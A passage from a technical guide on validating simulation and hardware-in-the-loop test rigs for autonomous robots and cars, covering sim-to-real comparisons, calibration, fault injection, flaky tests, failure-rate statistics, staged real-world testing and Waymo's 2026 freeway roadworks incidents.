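The researchers ran both systems on the real car, in pure simulation, in ViL and in mixed reality. The easy scenario had two obstacles in plain view on straight sections. The hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. For each system and scenario, the team drove the real car at least five times, and until it had succeeded at least four times, then did the same number of runs in the other set-ups. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road. They also ran a third scenario three times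 in each set-up except ViL, in a second room with a different floor, track and background.

The table gives the number of failed runs, with the average Fréchet distance from the real path in brackets.

| System and scenario | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.53 m) | 0 of 5 (0.43 m) | 0 of 5 (0.27 m) |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (3.25 m) | 5 of 5 (3.55 m) | 0 of 5 (0.30 m) |
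| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.31 m) | 0 of 5 (0.32 m) | 0 of 5 (0.19 m) |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 (1.37 m) | 2 of 8 (1.49 m) | 4 of 8 (0.84 m) |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (3.73 m) | Not run | 3 of 3 (0.40 m) |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (0.37 m) | Not run | 0 of 3 (0.15 m) |

In the easy scenario, every set-up gave the right verdict, including those with poor simulated images. In the hard scenario, the same simulator gave false alarms for the end-to-end system and false passes for the modular one. It also gave false passes for the end-to-end system in the second room, where the real camera saw unfamiliar surroundings that the simulator's unchanging scenery probably did not reproduce. No simple correction, such as treating the simulator as a little too strict, would fix all these errors.

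The end-to-end system failed all five hard runs in ViL, where it drove the real car, just as it had in simulation. Both set-ups used the same simulated images. The failures disappeared in mixed reality, which used real images of the room, and this suggests that the simulated images caused them.

A further test confirmed that the depth sensor caused the modular system's failures. The team bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight hard runs, as did the simulated one, and the distance between their paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The simulated car's movements were therefore good enough for this track, because the controller kept correcting its steering errors. The simulated sensor had detected obstacles too well, so the real system's weakness never appeared in simulation. Builders of other modular robots can run the same test.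 If bypassing perception makes the simulated and real results agree, they should improve the simulated sensors before spending more time on the simulated tyres.

The path distances predict the verdicts poorly. For the modular system in the hard scenario, the simulated paths were slightly closer to the real ones than the ViL paths were, yet simulation missed all the failures and ViL reproduced some. Mixed reality matched the failure count at a distance of 0.84 m, while simulation got the easy end-to-end verdicts right at 0.53 m. The failures probably also contributed to the largest distances. In simulation, the end-to-end car left the road less than halfway through the hard lap, so its path ended far from the real car's finish.

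Failures can differ even when their counts match. In ViL, the two modular failures happened at a different obstacle and a different part of the road from the real ones. In mixed reality, the collisions happened at the same place as in the real runs, but the car left the road at slightly different points.

If the modular system had the same true failure rate in simulation and reality, all four failures would fall among the real runs by chance about 4% of the time. The end-to-end result is much stronger evidence of a difference, since chance would produce that split only once in 252 times. There are too few runs to tell whether ViL, with two failures in eight, is closer to reality than simulation is. The tests used a toy-sized car, two indoor tracks and a simulator without photorealistic graphics. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators,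 though not of the same size.

For a HIL builder, the main limitation is that both systems ran on a workstation, so the experiment gives no evidence about quantisation, heat or delay on a target computer. Connecting the car's own computer to the same simulator on a bench would not have corrected the errors in the images or the simulated depth sensor.

### What published studies measure

Few studies trace an error through to the test result. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped in October 2026, 179 (76%) try to reduce the reality gap, and the other 56 only measure it. Most check their work in some way, and 132 compare simulated results directly with real ones. The most common measures concern sensor data (107 studies) and driving behaviour (96). Only 37 compare vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration, and 34 report safety outcomes, such as collisions. Only eight report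 a pass or fail rate or how often a human had to take over.

Only 61 studies use at least two of these four kinds of measure, nine use at least three, and three use all four. A study that reports only image similarity doesn't show whether differences in the images change how the vehicle drives, or whether the change in driving alters the verdict. Even a study that reports all four kinds may not test how one affects another, and the survey could not determine how many do. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies' unpublished practice may be better or worse.

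The delivery robot's builders can test these links on the rig by changing one thing at a time. If the real camera's noise is 30% stronger than the simulated noise, they raise the simulated noise to match and rerun the scenarios. The noise matters if, say, three passes become failures, but if no verdict changes, they can leave the camera model alone for now. They should also test errors together, since a weak brake and a late image may each be harmless alone but cause a collision when combined.

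### Calibration and held-out runs

When a comparison reveals an error, the builders calibrate the rig by adjusting its parameters until it matches the real runs. The rig will then agree with them whether or not it has become more realistic, so those runs can't be evidence that the rig is right.

Suppose the builders measure ten real stops from 3 m/s, with an average stopping distance of 1.05 m. A plant model with a brake delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s² gives 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m. A model with no delay and a deceleration of 4.3 m/s² also gives 1.05 m. Both fit the data, and more stops from 3 m/s would not distinguish them. From 1.5 m/s, however, the first model gives 0.34 m and the second 0.26 m, so a few real stops at that speed would show which one is wrong.

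Builders should set some real runs aside before calibrating and use them only to judge the result. These runs should differ from the calibration runs in speed, surface, direction and day. They should be whole drives instead of random images or moments, because two images taken 50 ms apart are nearly the same, and a model tuned on one will look good on the other.

*Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026) uses separate data for calibration and testing. Its rig has a real controller, data bus and motor to turn the steering wheel. Two numbers that describe how the car slips and understeers came from calibration recordings, and the tests used three held-out bends with radii of 140 to 190 m, at 39 to 65 km/h. All three bends turn left, so the tests would miss a steering error like the model car's if it occurred only when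 steering right.

Held-out runs lose value each time the builders adjust the brakes in response to the results, because they are gradually calibrating on those runs. To limit this, they can keep a final set of runs, use it once per release, and then replace it with new drives. Published improvements call for the same caution. Saeed and colleagues cite work by Kadian and colleagues, who tuned a simulator and raised the correlation between the simulated and real success rates of nine navigation models from 0.18 to 0.844. That rise is good evidence about a tenth model only if some of the models or runs were left out of the tuning.

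The builders should decide before the comparison how much error they can accept, and use the measured error to limit what they conclude from later tests. Suppose the real robot stopped up to 9 cm beyond where the rig predicted in the held-out runs. If the simulated robot then stops 20 cm short of a child's pushchair, the builders can be reasonably confident that the real one would stop in time. If it stops 6 cm short, the real robot might hit the pushchair, so they should record the result as undecided until they have improved the brake model or tested that stop on the real robot.

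### When to check again

A check covers only the robot, rig and conditions tested. Maghsoumi and Fallah point out that a single calibration is not enough for racing cars, because grip changes with speed, temperature and track surface. The delivery robot has the same problem, though the changes are slower. A plant model that matched it in June may be wrong in November, when the pavements are wet and the brake pads have worn by a millimetre.

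Not every change requires the full procedure:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Its response to real and simulated images at the same poses, then matched runs |
| New camera, lens or renderer | Sensor comparison, then matched runs |
| New tyres, brakes or load | Command replay and stops, then the scenarios closest to failing |
| Updated physics engine | Replay of the saved commands, then any scenario whose verdict has changed |
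| New computer, runtime or power setting | Latency and output checks, then matched runs at full speed |

Retraining the network is the easiest change to underestimate because the rig stays the same, but it made the electric van drift to the right. A new network may also rely on image details that the old one did not use and the renderer reproduces inaccurately.

A list like this depends on the builders' judgement about what each change can affect, which may be wrong. In the 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for experiments that compare partial and full rechecks after controlled changes, counting both the real driving saved and the wrong verdicts that the partial recheck misses. Until someone does this, the builders can limit the risk by including a few matched runs that seem unrelated to the change. If they keep the commands, poses and images recorded on every real run, they can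 also replay earlier drives through a new plant model overnight without taking the robot out of the workshop.

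## Running the tests and counting the failures

Once the rig matches the real robot closely enough, the builders can run thousands of tests without anyone standing near a moving machine. Each test needs a rule that a computer can apply to decide whether the robot passed.

### Pass conditions

A computer cannot check the requirement "The robot must stop for pedestrians" because it doesn't specify how close the robot may come or how early it can see the person. A measurable version might require the robot to stay at least 10 cm from a person who is standing still in its path, in plain view from 3 m away. The robot detects the person at 1.5 m and needs 1.35 m to stop, so it should pass with 5 cm to spare. A robot that never moved would also pass, so the test campaign needs a second condition, such as finishing a 200 m route within 90 seconds.

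The rig should log the smallest gap between the robot and the person in each test, as well as whether the robot passed. A robot that always stops 11 cm short of the person has the same perfect score as one that always stops 40 cm short, but slightly worn brakes would make the first robot fail.

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft, handled its requirements. The team wrote them in a formal language, and software turned each one into a monitor, a program that reads the aircraft's data and reports violations. One requirement was that a remote-control computer that loses its main controller must switch to the backup within 200 ms.

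The team tested each monitor first on log files, then in software-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop and flight tests, though not every monitor reached flight. Only the code connecting the monitor to its data changed between stages. The requirement stayed the same, so a pass on the rig meant the same as a pass in flight.

### Choosing scenarios

The builders need some scenarios to estimate how often the robot fails and others to find faults. Those for estimating failures should resemble ordinary work. The builders could draw stretches of pavement at random from the robot's planned routes, in proportion to how often it will drive them, and fix the list before the first run so that nobody drops a difficult stretch later. The scenarios for finding faults should deliberately include difficult conditions, such as glare, narrow gaps and people stepping out from behind vans.

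A failure rate is meaningless if it combines tests that search for failures with tests that estimate how often failures occur. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in simulation, using eight programs that search for dangerous traffic situations. Collisions occurred in 43 of 2,867 scenarios (1.5%) from one program and in 214 of 277 (77%) from another. The software was the same, so the difference came from the scenarios, and neither figure estimates how often a car running Apollo would crash.

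### Replay or closed loop

Several studies cited by Lambertenghi and colleagues found that replay of recordings and closed-loop simulation can show failures on different inputs. Replay misses errors that build up, such as the robot's slow drift towards the kerb, while a closed-loop run misses anything the renderer and plant model leave out, such as a puddle reflection that a real recording would contain.

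Volocopter's HIL tests replay simulated data or recorded flights on the aircraft's real hardware. Replay suits a monitor, which observes the flight without controlling it. Replay can also check the arithmetic and timing of the delivery robot's network on real images every night, but because that network steers, testing the pass conditions above requires a closed loop.

### Injecting faults

Engineers start fault injection with a run without faults, called the golden run. They then repeat the run with one fault added and compare the two. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a rig of this kind with a real car control unit, steering wheel and pedals. The rig adds faults to the messages on the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units, so engineers don't have to alter the control unit's software.

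For the delivery robot, the first faults might be these:

| Fault | How the rig produces it | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped images | The workstation withholds images, singly and in bursts | The robot stays on the pavement, and brakes once 250 ms have passed since the last image that led to a command |
| Delayed messages | The workstation holds back each image or speed reading, keeping its original time stamp | The robot slows down or stops before it leaves the path |
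| Lost camera | A relay disconnects the camera link during a bend | The robot brakes within 250 ms and reports the fault |
| Low voltage | A programmable power supply drops from 24 V to 20 V for half a second | The computer keeps running, or the robot brakes while it restarts |

The pattern of a fault matters as well as its size. If the rig drops 5% of images at random, the robot loses about one a second and travels an extra 15 cm before it sees the next. Five losses in a row would make it travel an extra 75 cm, but random drops would produce such a run only about once in two days of driving. A loose cable can easily cause one, so the rig has to drop several images in a row deliberately.

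The result of the low-voltage test also depends on what the plant model does when commands stop. If the simulated motors keep following the last command, the simulated robot drives on while its computer restarts. The real motor controller may do the same or cut the power, and the builders need to find out which before they trust the result.

Yuan and Kurdahi report how self-driving software on a real Jetson performed when the rig delayed camera images so long that the software had to discard them. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the simulated car completed its manoeuvre.

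| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Sharp turn | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

In overtaking, the success rate fell by nearly ten percentage points when image loss rose from 1% to 2%. Yuan and Kurdahi attribute this to overtaking's stronger dependence on a steady flow of images. A team that tested only vehicle following would have concluded that the software tolerates lost images fairly well.

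The same rig can flip single bits in the processor's registers to imitate hardware errors. Flips during the control calculations did the most harm, because those results go straight to the steering and pedals, and flips during perception did the least. These figures are not failure rates for the road, which would also depend on how often a real car loses images or suffers flipped bits.

Testers also have to confirm that the fault took effect. When Yuan and Kurdahi built their training scenarios, they rejected or corrected any in which the fault never triggered or the traffic got stuck. If a relay on the delivery robot opens only after the robot has finished the bend, a pass doesn't show that the robot can handle the fault during the bend.

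Yuan and Kurdahi measured weaknesses under artificial faults, while Baumeister and colleagues describe Volocopter's checks but not the defects those checks found. The satellite tests by Hobbs and colleagues are the clearest published example of defects found on a rig. They revealed an error in the pointing calculation and a network that sent commands too often.

### Why the same test gives different results

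In one scenario that Huai and colleagues examined, a car running Apollo crashed in four of 20 identical runs. The program that plans the car's path is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. But its input is the latest messages it has received about the car's position and the surrounding traffic. If a message arrives just after the planner starts instead of just before, the planner uses an older one and may choose a different path.

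Repeating a test does not always reproduce its failure. Huai and colleagues took 658 collision scenarios found by eight search programs and ran each one nine more times. Each round reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred every time. Small timing differences could cause similar variation in the delivery robot, because an image that arrives a millisecond too late can make the network act on the previous one, taken 50 ms earlier when the robot was 15 cm further back.

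Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) drew attention to this problem in driving simulators in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. More recently, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in the CARLA simulator for *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the number of violations, such as collisions or running red lights, varied between runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, but the driving models and scenarios also differed.

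Several likely causes of differences between repeated runs lie inside the simulators. Parallel tasks can finish in a different order each time, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Rounding errors then vary, as they do between runtimes, and a tiny difference in another car's position can grow into a different manoeuvre. A simulator may also read the time of day from the computer's clock.

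The model's output can also vary between runs. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested GR00T N1.7, a robot-arm model that generates each action from random noise, so it can grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next even if everything else is identical.

### Telling a flaky rig from an unstable model

When two runs differ, their logs usually show where the difference began. Osikowicz and colleagues compared runs step by step to find the first mismatch, which comes from the simulator if it is in the sensor data and from the driving model if the sensor data match but the commands differ. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the mismatch appeared within the first three sets of sensor data, so the cause was probably in how the simulator started each scenario. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, and the driving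 model caused nine of these.

On a HIL rig, the same data can also arrive at different times in different runs, so the log needs to include arrival times. The builders can then feed one run's saved images to the target computer several times and compare the steering commands, and feed one run's saved commands to the plant model several times and compare the paths. If the computer and the model both give repeatable results, the variation between runs comes from the timing between them.

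Variable timing can come from the rig or from the robot itself. If image delays vary by 20 ms on the rig but by 5 ms on the real robot, the rig is adding variation that its builders should remove. If the delays vary equally on both, the robot is close to its limit in that scenario, and the real robot would also fail occasionally.

Rerunning a failed test until it passes hides intermittent failures. A robot that fails a scenario 20% of the time would pass 96% of the time if testers allowed one rerun after a failure. A single run would miss the failure 80% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test report should therefore give the number of failures and runs, such as 4 failures in 20 runs.

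*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and giving more weight to results that match. Matching results are less likely to be due to chance, but both simulators may omit the same physical condition, such as wet leaves.

### What to record

A result is hard to investigate without a record of what produced it. In *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) propose keeping these items together for each run of a real test car: the vehicle's condition, the software version, a copy of the configuration, the scenario, the recorded data, the time and any review notes. Without the configuration, a later team may blame the algorithm for an effect that a changed sensor setting caused.

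The test record for a rig needs more entries, because the rig changes too. For the delivery robot, these would include the model file, the compiler and runtime, the computer's power setting and temperature, the versions of the renderer and physics engine, the plant model's parameters, the random seeds and the date of the last camera calibration. A script should collect them automatically, because people forget to write down changes that seem unimportant.

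### How many clean runs are enough

A campaign without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the robot fails with probability $p$ in each run, the probability of $n$ independent clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce them at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. After 300 runs without a failure, the builders can therefore state with 95% confidence that the robot fails in at most 1% of runs.

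One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the robot fails once in the 300 runs, the limit becomes 1.6%, and the builders would need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If they fix the fault, then strictly speaking the tests of the old software no longer count, and they have to start again.

The runs must also be independent. Thirty scenarios repeated ten times make 300 runs, but if the rig gives the same result every time, the repeats add no information and the limit is 3/30, or 10%.

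### How long it takes

The same rule applies to distance. To show that the robot fails at most once per million kilometres, the builders need 3 million kilometres without a failure. At 3 m/s, one rig covers 259 km a day, and 20 rigs running day and night cover about 5,200 km, so the test would take about 579 days. A single failure would extend this to about 915 days. A team that retrained its network every month would never finish.

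These figures exclude set-up time. Yuan and Kurdahi allow two minutes of set-up for each ten-minute run, which would lengthen 579 days to 694. They also estimate that their program, which uses a language model to write fault scenarios, cuts preparation time for 20 types of fault from 240 hours to about 3. The 1,000 runs still take 200 hours, because a rig with a real computer can't run faster than real time.

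Finishing in 30 days would take 386 rigs. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that their rig's hardware costs $5,000 or less, so 386 rigs would cost up to about $1.9 million. Software-only simulation is cheaper. Panerati and colleagues simulated drones at up to about 20 times real time on one laptop-class workstation, using small camera images. At that speed, 20 workstations could cover 3 million kilometres in 29 days, but the runs would provide no evidence about the real computer's timing or heat.

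The builders can also skip the empty pavement and simulate only encounters with obstacles. If the robot encounters an obstacle once per kilometre and each encounter takes 10 seconds to simulate, 20 rigs get through 3 million encounters in about 17 days. Two minutes of set-up per encounter would raise this to 226 days, so the rigs need to move from one encounter to the next with little delay. This method misses failures between encounters, and the builders have to know how often real robots encounter obstacles.

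### Why more runs don't correct the rig

The 3/n limit applies to the rig's simulated world and the scenarios its builders drew from it. Suppose wet leaves cover 2% of the distance on the robot's real routes, and the robot slides into something once every 20 km it drives on leaves. It then fails once per 1,000 km overall. If the simulated tyres always grip, the rig may record 3 million km without a failure and give a limit of one failure per million km, which is 1,000 times too low. Doubling the simulated distance would halve the limit and make it 2,000 times too low.

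A poor choice of scenarios causes a similar error even when the physics is right. If the rig models the leaves correctly but puts them on only 0.2% of the distance, it will show about one failure per 10,000 km. The builders can correct this by counting failures separately on leaves and on clear paving, then weighting each by its real share of the distance. They can't correct the first error that way, because the rig recorded no failures to weight.

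### Tracing a failure

When the robot clips a kerb on the rig, the cause may be the network, the computer, the simulated images or the simulated tyres. The quickest way to find out is to rerun the test with one of these changed at a time:

| Change | If the failure disappears, suspect |
|---|---|
| Run the 32-bit network on a workstation, with the target computer's measured delay added | Quantisation or the runtime |
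| Run the same workstation test again without the delay | Latency |
| Use images reconstructed from a real drive in place of rendered ones | The rendered images |
| Change the tyre friction or the physics engine | The plant model |
| Drive the real robot round the same bend, with a soft kerb | Something in the rig |

Panerati and colleagues can run their drone software entirely on a workstation, then on a real Jetson, and then with real radios between the drones. A failure that appears only in the third set-up probably lies in the radio link. But moving to the Jetson changes both the hardware and the software, because the Jetson runs the object detector with a different runtime and 16-bit weights. A failure that first appears in the second set-up could therefore come from the chip's speed, its heat or the arithmetic.

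The logs help narrow down the cause of a failure. When a car leaves its planned path, Cheng and colleagues recommend checking the plan, control commands, estimated position, vehicle response and message delays together. When the detector loses an object, they go back to the sensor data and check that the recording is complete.

An intermittent failure has to be tested with repeated runs in every set-up. If the robot clips the kerb in 4 of 20 runs before a change and in none of 20 after it, the change may have had no effect, because all four failures would fall in the first group by chance about 5% of the time. With 10 failures before the change and none after, that probability is less than 1 in 4,000.

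It therefore helps to make the failure more frequent first. Valle and colleagues do this by shortening the test. In their example, a camera-steered rover drives round a track marked by 20 points and leaves the track at point 17. The failure persists when the rover starts at point 9 and then at 13, but disappears when it starts at 15, so the method selects 14. The method repeats candidate runs and compares the failures statistically, because one pass or failure could be chance. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original ones.

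That work used software-only simulation. On a HIL rig, starting a test partway through a run also changes the state of the computer. If the robot clips the kerb in the twelfth minute because its chip has overheated, a test that starts on a cool chip a few seconds before the kerb will pass every time. The builders should warm the computer up first, and if the failure then returns, they have found its cause.

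Replaying recorded messages is another way to make a failure repeatable. Huai and colleagues' tool, DeFT, records the messages that Apollo's programs exchange during a run. For each path the planner produced, DeFT works out which messages the planner had probably read, runs the planner on those alone and checks that it produces the same path. DeFT reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 paths exactly, while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced about 1,100 on average. It also reproduced the faulty path behind each of the 658 collisions.

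Such a replay shows whether a corrected planner still makes the same mistake from the same inputs, but not whether the car then gets through safely, because a different path would have led to different inputs. After the fix, the builders have to rerun the original scenario in the closed loop at least as many times as it took to see the failure.

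## Deciding what has to be tested in the real world

Extra runs can't reveal a cause of failure that the rig leaves out, so the builders have to decide which hazards to test on the rig and which to test on a closed track or on real pavements. The list of real, simulated and absent parts that they wrote when they designed the rig contains most of the information they need.

### Sorting hazards by cause

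"The robot hits a person" is too broad to assign to one kind of test. The chip might overheat and delay an image, the network might miss a dark coat, or the tyres might slide. The builders should list each cause separately and ask what the rig had in its place:

- If the part behind the cause was real on the rig and did its normal job there, the rig can test for it.
- If a model replaced the part, and the builders checked that model against held-out real runs in the same conditions, a pass on the rig counts when the margin is larger than the measured error. Closer results go to the track.
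- If nobody has checked the model in those conditions, the builders measure the real behaviour on the track first.
- If nobody modelled the cause, the test belongs on the track when the builders can create the cause on purpose, and in the field when they can't.

Part of the delivery robot's list might look like this:

| Possible cause | What the rig had | Where to test |
|---|---|---|
| The chip overheats and images wait | The real computer in its housing, at a guessed outdoor temperature | Rig, then one drive on a hot day |
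| The 8-bit network misses a person | The real network, with simulated images that the builders checked only in daylight | Rig for daylight, track for dusk |
| The brakes are too weak | A brake model that came within 9 cm of held-out stops | Rig if the robot passes by more than 9 cm, otherwise track |
| The tyres slide on wet leaves | A friction value from a handbook | Track, with real leaves |
| Raindrops cover part of the lens | Nothing | Track, with a garden hose, then field |
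| A child runs round the robot to see what it does | Nothing | Field, at low speed, with an attendant |

The robot's braking has to be tested on a track. On the rig, the robot stops 15 cm from a person, 5 cm more than the pass condition requires, but the brake model may be wrong by 9 cm, which is more than that margin.

Builders tend to count parts as real too readily. Ariane 501's inertial units, which engineers had tested separately, would not count as real here, and neither would Starliner's emulators.

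Two causes can also combine to produce a failure that neither produces alone. Suppose the network detects people at 1.5 m in daylight but at 1.46 m at dusk, and the robot needs 1.35 m to stop. At dusk it stops 11 cm away and passes. With brakes 5% weaker it needs 1.39 m, so in daylight it again stops 11 cm away and passes. At dusk with the weaker brakes, it stops 7 cm away and fails. A combination should be tested wherever its less well-tested cause would be, which here is the track.

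The people who fill in this table usually built the rig, so they may have overlooked whatever it leaves out. Any cause that could injure someone should therefore get a few real tests, even if the rig seems to cover it. A robot can make twenty stops in front of a foam dummy in an afternoon. Passing all twenty would show only that it fails less than about 14% of the time, but the tests would expose a brake model that is badly wrong.

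### What usually needs a real test

Unusual surfaces are hard to model because a friction coefficient describes firm, uniform ground. Gravel moves under the wheel, and a drain cover or a patch of ice may lie under only one wheel. If the delivery robot brakes with its left wheels on dry paving and its right wheels on wet leaves, the left side brakes with its full 300 newtons and the right side with only 147. With the left and right wheels 0.5 m apart, the difference produces a torque of about 38 newton-metres that turns the robot left. A plant model with one friction value for all four wheels would not produce this torque.

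Weather affects sensors in ways that depend on the housing. Software can add raindrops to a rendered image, but real drops run, merge and dry at a rate that depends on the lens coating, the wind and the angle of the glass. Mist can form inside the lens cover when a robot leaves a warm shop on a cold day. Engineers can spray the lens with a hose to check whether water causes the network to make errors, and drive in the rain to find out how long the lens stays wet.

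Vibration depends on speed as well as on the ground. Cobbles 10 cm apart shake a robot 30 times a second at 3 m/s. If the camera mount wobbles by 0.5° either way at that frequency, a 10 ms exposure can smear the image by about 0.8°, or 13 pixels for a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over 80°. At half the speed, the robot shakes 15 times a second and the same mount may hardly move. The builders need to drive over the cobbles at several speeds, because the slowest run may not cause the least vibration.

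Long wear needs real service because rust, dried grease and hardened rubber take months to appear, however hard a load rig works.

Radio problems rarely appear on a bench, where cables carry data that the product would send through the air. Satellite positioning also suffers from multipath, in which a signal bounces off a wall or a glass roof before it reaches the receiver. If the bounce adds 15 m to the signal's path, that satellite seems 15 m too far away, and the estimated position can be metres out. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026) covers multipath, sensor interference and changing greenhouses in an account of eight years of field data from Burro, which makes farm robots. Because Burro chose what to publish about its own product, the account is evidence that these conditions occur in ordinary work but a weak guide to how often. Changing greenhouses matter for tests that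 use reconstructed scenes, because a reconstruction from March might show bare benches in a row that plants fill by June.

People's reactions may be the hardest to simulate. A simulated pedestrian follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a real one watches the robot and responds to it. A person and a robot that both move to the same side to let the other pass can block each other several times. Engineers are poor stand-ins for the public because they know where the robot will stop. In proposed guidance for the UN's new rules on driverless vehicles, the European Commission asks manufacturers not to limit test users to engineers and to cover a broad range of behaviour among other road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

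### Testing in stages

Real-world tests should begin where a failure does the least harm. For the delivery robot, that means restrained tests, then a closed track, then limited service.

In the restrained stage, the robot first runs on a stand with its wheels off the ground, to check whether the motors turn the right way and whether the emergency stop cuts the power. It then drives on a tether. At 1 m/s the robot has 50 joules of kinetic energy, so a tether that stretches by 30 cm stops it with an average pull of 167 newtons, which an adult can hold. At 3 m/s the average pull would be 1,500 newtons, and the tether would need an anchor in the ground.

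The builders lay out leaves, kerbs and foam dummies on the closed track and work through the table rows they assigned to it. On the same days, they can also collect the matched runs for checking the rig.

In limited service, a few robots run on a few streets in good weather, each with an attendant who carries a stop button. An attendant who takes one second to react has to notice a problem 3.75 m ahead of a robot moving at 3 m/s, but only 1.1 m ahead at 1 m/s. The robots should therefore start slowly and speed up once the attendants rarely need the button, with the builders deciding in advance what counts as "rarely". The van trials in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* worked this way, with an acceptance rule set beforehand.

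California requires stages like these for driverless cars. A manufacturer has to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service, and each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). According to a California Assembly document, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, six have received one to test without a driver, and three have received one to deploy without a driver.

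Fifty thousand miles is enough to find frequent faults but far too few to measure a crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that put human drivers at 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a human would average about 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance of driving that distance without a crash. By the 3/n rule, a car would have to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash to show that it is no worse than a human.

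### Sending field logs back to the rig

Each time an attendant presses the button, the robot should save its images, commands, speeds and estimated positions from before and after the event. Proposed amendments to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would require image recording from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after. The delivery robot covers 21 m of pavement in the first seven seconds, which is enough to investigate a collision with a bin but not to explain a chip that took eleven minutes to overheat. A second log could store temperature, latency and battery voltage once a second for the whole day. Ten four-byte readings a second take up only 1.4 MB in ten hours.

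The builders then rebuild the event on the rig and run it, several times if the failure is intermittent. If the simulated robot fails in the same way, they have a new scenario for testing a fix. If it passes, the result is a false pass, and the rig lacks something that mattered on the pavement. They add a row to the table for that cause, assign it to the track, and look for what is missing.

An exact copy of one event makes a narrow test. If the robot drove into roadworks fenced off with orange netting, a fix might teach the network to avoid orange netting and nothing else. The builders could vary the scene with four barrier colours, three post spacings, and day or dusk, which gives 24 runs, or 12 minutes of testing at 30 seconds each. They should keep some of the logged events out of this work so that they have fresh ones to judge the fix with.

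### Waymo's cars and freeway roadworks

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Before that, it had tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

Waymo's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes failures the following spring. In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The filing attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed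 to recognise the roadworks, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software change.

Waymo resumed freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

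The recall filing describes what the cars did on the road but not any earlier tests, so the case can't show whether a rig would have caught the problem. It does show how a known hazard can come back in another form. The April cars passed signs on a ramp, and the May cars passed between cones beside an open lane. A test scenario copied from the April events would not have included those cones.

The dates also matter when counting failures. Five events happened on one day and seven on another, probably because cars with the same software met the same roadworks. Twenty delivery robots that share one network would tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Their builders should count the different roadworks the robots have passed safely, because twenty robots passing the same one is closer to one test than to twenty.

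In the study that TechSpot describes, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, but an average like that can hide an error that the cars repeat in one uncommon situation. California's restriction covered only freeways, and the delivery robot's builders should similarly be able to stop using their robots in rain, in darkness or near roadworks without ending the service.

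### What the UN rules ask of a rig

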